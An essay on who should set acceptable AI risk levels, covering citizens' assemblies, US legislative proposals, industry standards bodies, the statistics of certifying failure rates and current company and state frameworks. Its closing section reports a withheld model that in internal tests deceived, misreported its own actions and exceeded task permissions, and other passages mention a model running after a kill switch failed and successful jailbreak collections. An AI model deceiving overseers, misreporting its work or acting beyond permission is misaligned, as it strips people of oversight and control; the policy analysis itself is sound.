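| White House accord | Company teams, hired auditors and directors | Whether a company's controls work | Access inside the company | A voluntary promise | Nobody penalizes a breach |

### Assemblies for the whole world

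In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that people chosen by lot help govern AI. Landemore would still prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one, but warned in August 2026 that there might not be time. Landemore instead suggested a three-tier process that begins quickly and becomes more thorough.

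In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution for AI", with separate results for each region so that real disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly. The United Nations would convene the global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

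Landemore starts with the companies because nobody else can reach so many people at once. By mid-2026, ChatGPT and Meta AI each had about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. Even if nobody used more than one of them, their users would make up only about a third of the world's population. Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative sample would give the draft limited legitimacy, but she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is reassuring about rules that people can revise, but less so about the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

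Landemore also worries about AI models summarising the answers. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. Landemore suggests having several models argue with one another and record their disagreements, though she notes that a few companies would still control all of them.

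The questions would also leave much of the safety level undecided. Most people would presumably say that AI should never help anyone build a biological weapon, but no developer can guarantee that. Someone would still have to decide how small the chance of such help must be, and that discussion would probably have to wait for the slower tiers.

No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which has gained influence over decades. She hopes that countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and AI chips. But the plan is designed around a shortage of time, so such slow influence suits it poorly. The threat of losing chips is also weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

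In September, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly that they think could give the United States and China the assurance they need in their stag hunt, a situation in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too. They want the assembly to reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments, so that every side could trust its account. An agency of either country could hardly earn the other's trust in this role.

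Citizens in a global assembly can't tell by themselves whether a company is secretly training a larger model than it has admitted. They would need inspectors, and a suspicious government would ask who had chosen them. The assembly might help by picking inspectors from several countries and setting the limits they check. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population by country, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States, a balance American officials might dislike. Members could also come under pressure at home, and those from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments. A secret ballot would protect their votes but not what they said in discussion.

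Deliberation across borders has some precedent. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global citizens' assembly that would deal with climate change first. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together around 2,000 randomly selected people from across the European Union. The participants' countries already share a parliament and a court, however, so the panels had less distrust to overcome than an assembly of Americans and Chinese would.

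Governments have begun to make their own agreements. In November 2026 Canada joined five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the leaders of the G20 group of large economies to ratify a global agreement on AI in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the main rivals, but ordinary citizens would have no direct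 part in it.

### A citizens' council backed by government contracts

Frazier's plan relies on the US government's power as a customer, so it needs no treaty. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, and a developer would have to train its model on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could all submit constitutions, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would analyse the submissions and study how models trained on them behave. If AI advanced so much that a constitution became inadequate, CAISI could call the council back early.

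Members would have far more time to learn than people who meet for a few weekends, and choosing a constitution is easier than writing one. But members could choose only from what others had submitted. AI companies have the staff to write detailed constitutions and the computing power to test them, so they would probably supply many of the best-prepared options.

Offering three constitutions makes sense for tone or political neutrality, where users want different things, but it works badly for protecting third parties, because a developer could pick the one least strict about misuse. The council could solve this by requiring all three to include the same precisely stated minimum protections.

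Frazier expects few developers to give up federal contracts, and he thinks many private buyers would want models that meet the same standard. He would also let developers offer other models, so a company could sell a cautious model to the government and a looser one to the public. The standard would then protect government offices from a badly behaved model, but it would not protect a hospital from an attacker who used the looser one.

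The testing centre would also need more money. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The government has since changed the centre's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### How much power a developer hands over

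A developer could also give a public body power over its own decisions without waiting for the government. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of such power, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The paper's example is a set of rules about AI persuasion, but the same scale can apply to decisions about a model's safety level.

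| Democracy level | What the public body does | What this could mean for a safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer sets the level alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends a level, and the developer interprets the advice |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly's level applies unless the developer changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer must apply the assembly's level if it is feasible |
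| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | Every new frontier model triggers a new assembly |
| 5 | Governs the process too | Public bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

Meta's forums fit level 1, since the company was not bound by their advice. The scale also makes a broken promise easier to spot. When Macron said he would pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", he seemed to offer at least level 2, but the government and parliament treated many of them as advice.

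Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision. They would judge the quality of the process, the developer's ability to carry out the result and the public's trust before moving to a higher level. One company could use different levels for different decisions, for example level 2 for releasing a model and level 4 for the rules that shape its behaviour.

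They argue that companies have reasons to give up some control, because a public process may harm them less than strict regulation or a loss of trust. This seems plausible for a dispute over how a chatbot should discuss religion, but less so when an assembly's decision would delay a valuable model while competitors went ahead. A company that had promised to obey might then try to avoid doing so, and the public would need a contract or a law to enforce the promise. Even if one developer set its model at level 3, people would still be exposed to misuse of another company's model at level 0.

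### Whether AI needs new democratic bodies

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argued in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023) that more public participation in AI decisions is the wrong goal. He thinks much of AI development doesn't need the democratic justification that state power needs, and that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. He also argues that participation takes a lot of time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook moral problems. He would instead make the administrative and executive bodies that already make public decisions more democratic.

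His argument about justification is strongest for decisions that affect only a company and its customers. It is weaker for a safety level that exposes strangers to harm, because they have not agreed to anything. But his argument about duplication applies to those risks too, since legislatures and agencies already set limits for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Voters can remove the politicians responsible for those limits, but they cannot remove the members of a citizens' assembly.

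Supporters of new bodies reply that legislatures have been too slow and too easily influenced. Frazier complains that Congress passed nothing after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-assisted hacking in 2026. According to Kornbluh, industry influence and slow procedures had already weakened expert agencies before the Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss most of their heads at will. Rose also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI.

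These are good reasons to want something better, but they don't show that an assembly would be better. An American assembly would need Congress or the president to make its decisions binding, and a legislature that won't pass an AI law may not enforce an assembly's recommendations either. An assembly would be more useful against industry influence, because its members don't need campaign money and return to their ordinary lives afterwards. It could also protect hesitant politicians from some criticism by showing that a strict limit has support among people who have heard the objections to it. Himmelreich could accept such an assembly to improve an agency's work, as long as the agency remained responsible for the decision.

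### What the new Congress could do

The US Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027. Democrats will have at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI bill would need at least four Republicans. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin, who favours slowing AI down, thinks a strong law is unlikely to get that many votes at the current level of concern.

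Members of Congress have made several proposals, most of which Kornbluh describes. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require the biggest companies to be able to reliably shut down their most advanced systems. A bill from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide use inside a company, and would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. Senator Mark Kelly would give technical, security and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

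The proposals differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. If elected politicians banned recursive self-improvement, they would be deciding that it is too risky whatever its benefits. Under Kelly's plan, experts would choose the safeguards and therefore how much risk remains. The plan resembles the laboratory containment levels that Cambridge relied on in its decision about genetics, but in Cambridge a public board chose the highest level at which researchers could work. Congress could ask a citizens' panel to set a similar limit for AI once experts had defined the hazards.

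Independent evaluators need a limit to compare their results with, and someone needs the power to stop a release that exceeds it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that testers can't change what companies do without other tools. She also co-wrote a paper warning that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

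Kornbluh wants an expert agency with its own funding and strict deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically. Congress used this method in the 1980s, when it banned dumping certain hazardous wastes on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. A strict default would give companies that might otherwise slow the agency down a reason to help it finish.

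Congress can also act without the president. Its committees, unlike any citizens' assembly, can make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin suggests asking them which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. A hearing that made such facts public would improve any later decision, whether politicians or citizens made it.

### Bodies run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December,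 they do not seem to have announced a launch or a chief executive.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but slowed down after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected to new rules, according to 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also work out what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice, which could make those promises easier to check.

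The AI authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. The AI authority would start without compulsory membership or federal supervision. 李 also reports that the companies don't expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, so the weakest-link problem would remain.

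Covering more developers would create another problem, because the largest companies could write standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the companies' requests for exemptions from competition law potential "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An independent regulator could reduce both problems by applying the standards to every sufficiently capable model and checking that each requirement lowers risk.

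The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but commits them to less joint action. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and review by their boards. The administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

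CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set some deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

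None of these milestones sets an acceptable level of risk. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls allow more harm than the public would tolerate. The company also hires the auditor, who may want to keep the contract. The accord could still help a public body later, because audited records are better evidence than a company's own summary.

Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The standards authority and the accord might help with transparency if they publish their findings. But neither lets the public choose or remove the people in charge, so neither has much authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

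### Who sets limits and who handles emergencies

Many of these proposals would work better as parts of one system than as rivals. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Citizens would set values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. Officials would choose an emergency response within bounds that citizens had helped set.

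Time is one reason for this division. Fladgate reports that on 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. No assembly could have met that quickly, and its members would not have known which machines to disconnect. Giving members all the technical details might also have helped someone repeat the incident. But an assembly could have decided months earlier how long a company may let a model run out of control before telling the government, and whether officials may then shut down a service that hospitals use.

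Frazier divides the work similarly, with citizens choosing the constitutions and government specialists testing models. He also argues that people should keep control of decisions that allow time for judgement, since AI systems will make other decisions in seconds.

Citizens' value judgements are harder to separate from specialists' factual ones when the evidence is unclear. If an assembly lets officials shut down a model that poses "a serious danger to the public", specialists have to decide what counts as serious, which is a value judgement the assembly was supposed to make. A threshold probability of harm would leave them less discretion, but they may not be able to estimate the probability during an emergency. Citizens could instead tell officials which mistake to prefer, for example by allowing a shutdown of up to 48 hours whenever specialists disagree about whether a model is under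 control.

People who review a decision after learning how it turned out tend to judge it by the result. They may excuse a company that took a reckless risk if nothing went wrong, and blame a careful company that was unlucky. Reviewers should therefore study what the decision-makers knew at the time before learning the outcome, where news coverage hasn't already revealed it. A new panel would probably judge more fairly than the one that set the limits, whose members might not want to admit that their rules were at fault.

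### Who counts as the public

All these institutions need a way to decide whose interests count. Ovadya and colleagues list the "constituent population" among the inputs to a democratic process, so somebody has to choose it before the process begins. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. People can't settle it by voting alone, because they would first have to know who was entitled to vote.

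One common answer is to include in the vote everyone who has to obey the decision. An American safety law would bind companies in the United States, so Americans would decide. Another is to include everyone the decision affects, which seems fairer when a model released in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. But who is affected depends on what the voters choose. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a vote should therefore include everyone any possible choice might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. That seems excessive for most decisions, but less so for an AI model that people can use or misuse almost anywhere.

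Two more invented groups, each the same size as the others, show how much the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. Group F lives abroad and doesn't use the model, but its hospitals face the same attacks. It values the three steps up in safety at 8, 7 and 5, and gives up nothing for them. Group G also lives abroad, in a country with few doctors, and relies on the model for medical advice. It values the steps at 4, 2 and 1, but each extra layer of safeguards blocks answers worth 14 to it.

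| Who counts | Total value of each step | Total cost of each step | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 43, 31, 17 | 20 | 2 |
| A to E and F | 51, 38, 22 | 20 | 3 |
| A to E and G | 47, 33, 18 | 34 | 1 |
| Everyone | 55, 40, 23 | 34 | 2 |

Including foreigners could therefore make the right level stricter or looser, depending on which foreigners are included. If F alone were added to a majority vote, level 1 would tie with levels 2 and 3 instead of winning. When everyone counts, the efficient level is again 2. But F and G largely cancel each other out in this example, which a real government couldn't assume would happen.

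A national legislature is unlikely to give foreigners a vote. It could still require its agency to estimate harms and benefits abroad, and an assembly could hear from foreign witnesses even if only citizens voted. G could then explain what a blocked answer means in a place without a doctor. But the assembly would not have to give that testimony any weight, and an international agreement would protect foreigners better.

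Non-users are easier to include, because a lottery drawn from the whole population will reach them, though a consultation through chatbots won't. In Meta's forum, non-users were generally more cautious than users. Some non-users are too poor to pay for AI, while others object to it on principle, so organisers should not treat them as one group.

Children can't vote in national elections, although they will live with the results longest. Adults usually have to speak for them, but older children can explain much of what matters to them. In 2022, Ireland held an assembly on biodiversity loss for 35 young people aged 7 to 17, alongside one for adults. A similar group could tell an AI assembly about harms its members might miss, such as classmates making fake sexual images of one another. It seems reasonable to take children's evidence seriously without asking young children to judge very small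 risks.

Future people can't give evidence. How much the decision affects them depends on the type of harm. A scam this year or a one-year delay to a new medicine will have little effect on someone born in 2150. Human extinction would prevent that person from ever living, and a lasting loss of control over AI could shape their whole life. Counting future people therefore mainly strengthens the case for preventing irreversible disasters. If everyone's values are added up, however, future people could be numerous enough to outweigh everyone alive today, which is the difficulty with longtermism.

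Deliberation avoids some of this difficulty, because an advocate can argue for future people without anyone deciding how many votes they should get. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060, and they took a longer view than residents who spoke for the present. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can't overrule public bodies but can make recommendations they must answer. A similar advocate could question an AI developer about irreversible risks and require a public reply. Nobody can check whether the people of 2150 would agree with the advocate, so it is safer to give the advocate a right to be heard than a veto.

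## From a public judgement to a release decision

Suppose a citizens' assembly has chosen safety level 2 and the government has agreed to enforce it. The developer's staff still need to know whether they may release the model they have just trained. Someone has to turn the assembly's judgement into a risk threshold, identify which abilities would put a model over that threshold, test for those abilities, and then decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. Each step involves further value judgements, which people often mistake for technical details.

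### From a judgement to a number

An assembly might conclude that a new model is acceptable only if it makes successful attacks on hospitals "hardly any more common". A regulator can't check that, so someone has to replace it with a figure, such as one extra successful attack a year. The figure is easier to enforce but leaves out much of what the members meant. They may have worried about emergency wards far more than billing offices, or accepted the risk only because they expected the model to help doctors. The assembly should therefore choose the figure itself, or at least approve the one that experts propose.

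Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators outside AI seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. Shipping regulators tried to calculate theirs by estimating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measured by company revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it.

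The number of dangers that one limit covers also matters. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI regulator kept adding separate limits, ten dangers that each just met a limit of one in a thousand would add up to a risk of about one in a hundred. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers, in their safety frameworks, mostly judge one danger at a time and often don't explain how to judge the total.

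In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority certify AI systems in two stages. After public deliberation, the authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. Testers could measure the system against that rate only after this decision. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which means accepting the crashes that still happen at that speed. They point out that even aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment, and could not have come from engineering alone.

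They are right to put the value judgement first, since a test without an agreed failure rate has no pass mark. But they don't say how the public should deliberate, and they expect regulators and developers to choose the range of conditions. The choice of conditions can matter as much as the rate. A braking system certified only for clear weather might meet a very strict limit and still fail in fog.

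### From a number to an ability

A developer can't directly observe how many attacks its AI model will cause, so it needs a risk model, an account of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm. Suppose 200 criminal groups try to break into hospital computers each year and 5% succeed, for ten successful attacks. If the assembly accepts one more successful attack a year, the AI model can raise the success rate to no more than 5.5%. The developer can test for this by measuring how much the model helps people of similar skill in a simulated break-in. A more capable model that would raise the rate to 10% could still meet the limit if its safeguards stopped nine in ten groups from using it.

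The 5.5% depends on a guess about the number of attackers, though it looks like a technical figure. If 400 groups try next year, the same model will cause two extra attacks, and the developer's test results will not change. It will also cause two if the safeguards on the more capable model stop only eight groups in ten. Somebody has to decide how cautious to be, by planning for either a typical year or a bad one, and the assembly may never hear about that decision.

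Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the estimates seem unreliable. This is reasonable while the estimates are poor. But it also lets a company replace the public's weighing of harms and benefits with its own, so a regulator should at least have to approve the exception.

The limit in this example covers only marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that already exist, as long as it is expressed as absolute harm, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

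The dispute is about which baseline to use. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, either of which alone would cause ten extra attacks on hospitals a year. Once the first developer releases its model, the second can truthfully report that its own adds almost no risk, because criminals already have an equivalent. The first can then cite the second's model as a reason not to withdraw its own. Both models pass the test, even though together they cause ten extra attacks a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

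A public body could prevent this by fixing the baseline at, say, the number of attacks in 2022. A fixed baseline would also stop risk from building up as each model is compared with its predecessor. The body would then have to divide the permitted increase among developers, which would be difficult, but at least the public would know the total.

### What three million tests can show

Suppose the public accepts one failure in a million conversations, where a failure means that the model gives a dangerous dose for a common medicine. Testers run $n$ independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, they need enough trials that a model exactly at the limit would produce a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

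$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, they need about three million trials. To allow for one failure, they need about 4.7 million. At one trial a second, three million would take 35 days, but a thousand copies of the model could finish in under an hour.

Passing is harder than the limit suggests, as the chance of a clean run at different failure rates shows.

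| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in three million trials |
|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |
| 1 in 3 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |

A model that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail the test, and one that is ten times safer will still fail about a quarter of the time. Testers could pass more safe models by requiring less than 95% confidence, but they would also pass more models that exceed the limit. Choosing 95% is therefore another decision about how cautious to be, although most people would leave it to a statistician.

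The method suits everyday failures. Testers can sample real questions and recognise a wrong dose, and a failure during testing hurts nobody. They still have to vary the trials, because a million rewordings of one question about one medicine provide much less evidence than a million different questions. Wording can matter too, and Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

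Levy and Perl estimate the failure rates of image-recognition systems with a method that needs fewer trials. They make many small random changes to an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, testers can calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence level, even if none did during the test. They then repeat this for other photographs and average the results.

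In tests on networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure. For language models with random typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, but in two comparisons the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 6% one, but it equals 1,700 failures in a million, so these results are little evidence that the method is reliable at a limit of one in a million.

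Levy and Perl also suggest using a standard statistical inequality to calculate in advance how many samples testers would need to verify a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. If the margin of error has to be as small as the limit, they would need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ samples, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million a second. Levy and Perl's case for fixing the limit before testing is therefore stronger than their case that testers could verify a very low one.

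### Catastrophes and attackers

Testers can't run three billion trials to check a one-in-a-billion limit on the risk of a pandemic. Aviation engineers avoid needing that many test flights by testing the parts of an aircraft and combining the results. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can't easily do the same, because a model and the filter that checks its answers may have been trained on similar data and fail on the same request. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the combination look much safer than it is.

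Risk analysts can instead estimate the chance of each step towards a disaster. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one person to manipulate the total, but errors in the estimates multiply. If each assessor gives their step a 10% chance of success, the estimated chance of the whole attack is one in 100,000. If the correct figure for each step is 20%, the chance is about one in 3,100, or 32 times as high.

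Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't send requests at random. Someone who finds the one request in a million that gets past the safeguards can repeat it and share it. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks against models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

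A better measure of protection against attackers is the skill, time and money they would need to get past it. An assembly could decide, for example, that the safeguards must withstand a skilled team with a month and $100,000, and the regulator could pay such teams to try to break them. If the teams failed, a cleverer one might still succeed, but the public would know what kind of attacker the developer had prepared for.

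### Whom experts would put in charge

In autumn 2024, researchers working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed AI experts about who should set thresholds. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
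|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people. Many members would speak for organisations with something to gain or lose, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly. A representative of a trade union or hospital association may know more than a randomly chosen citizen, but the citizen is freer to change her mind.

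The experts also wanted to hear more from researchers (1.43) and civil society (1.28) than from the general public (0.66), although the public's rating was still positive. Some doubted that members of the public knew enough to help. A lack of knowledge matters more when estimating a risk than when deciding whether to accept it. Experts may also overrate the value of consulting other experts.

They were lukewarm about every method of choosing a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Inferring a limit from the risks people take in daily life scored −0.02. None of the methods they rated involved asking the public directly how much risk to accept. Most agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders (1.56) and that conflicts of interest could affect how people set them (1.54). But they were evenly balanced (0.00)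 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

Private-sector participants were neutral (−0.08) about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the others favoured it (0.70). The private-sector participants may have been neutral because they know how poor the estimates are. But companies also gain from not linking the two, because without the link it is hard to show that their capability thresholds permit more harm than the public accepts.

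### Who decides under the current rules

The law in Europe and California requires developers to explain their risk limits but mostly lets them choose what those limits are. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they are appropriate, and release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It can define the tiers entirely by what a model can do, so it never has to state a probability of harm. The European Commission can challenge the company's reasoning and, under the AI Act, order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

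The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for abilities that testers failed to bring out, improvements to the model after the tests, and safeguards that people manage to get around. For instance, if testers usually find only 80% of what a model can do, a company with a threshold of 50% on some test should act when a model scores 40%. Companies often leave out such margins. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that each call for stronger safeguards.

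California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that certain incidents will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents include AI-assisted weapons attacks and a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Large developers must publish their own thresholds and explain how they use them in release decisions. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own published rules, but no official has to approve a release.

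Companies can set a different threshold in their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe in California but fall below OpenAI's definition. An internal group at OpenAI advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

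Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments also depend on their competitors. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the policy that took effect in February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

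There is a case for clauses that let a company relax its safety limit after a competitor exceeds it. If criminals can already use an equally dangerous model, a careful company that holds back gives up the benefits of its own model and protects hardly anyone. But under such clauses the least careful competitor effectively sets the limit instead of the public, and the company that wants to relax it also judges whether the conditions are met. An assembly should decide in advance whether its limit still applies after another developer breaks it. If the limit can be relaxed, a regulator, not the company, should confirm that the breach has happened.

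### A model that missed its developer's own standard

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

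In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. However, it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the gains weren't enough.

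Suppose that in every 1,000 tasks, one version of a model gives up on 100 and oversteps its permission once, while another gives up on 40 and oversteps three times. The second version finishes 60 more tasks but takes two more unauthorised actions, so choosing it means accepting one more such action for every 30 extra tasks finished. The user gains from the finished tasks, but someone else may suffer if the model enters a computer system without permission. Further testing cannot determine whether that trade-off is fair.

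OpenAI deserves some credit for withholding a model it could have sold, and for doing so the day before its annual developer conference. But it gave the press no figures for how often the model misled people or what rate would have been acceptable. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was being strict or the model was far below any reasonable standard. They also can't tell whether the next model has met the same standard or a looser one.

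The case also shows that a public limit could be too narrow. If an assembly had set limits only for weapons and cyberattacks, a model that misreported its work might have met all of them. A limit on public release could also miss risks from internal use. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe wherever it uses them but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about how developers make decisions about internal use.

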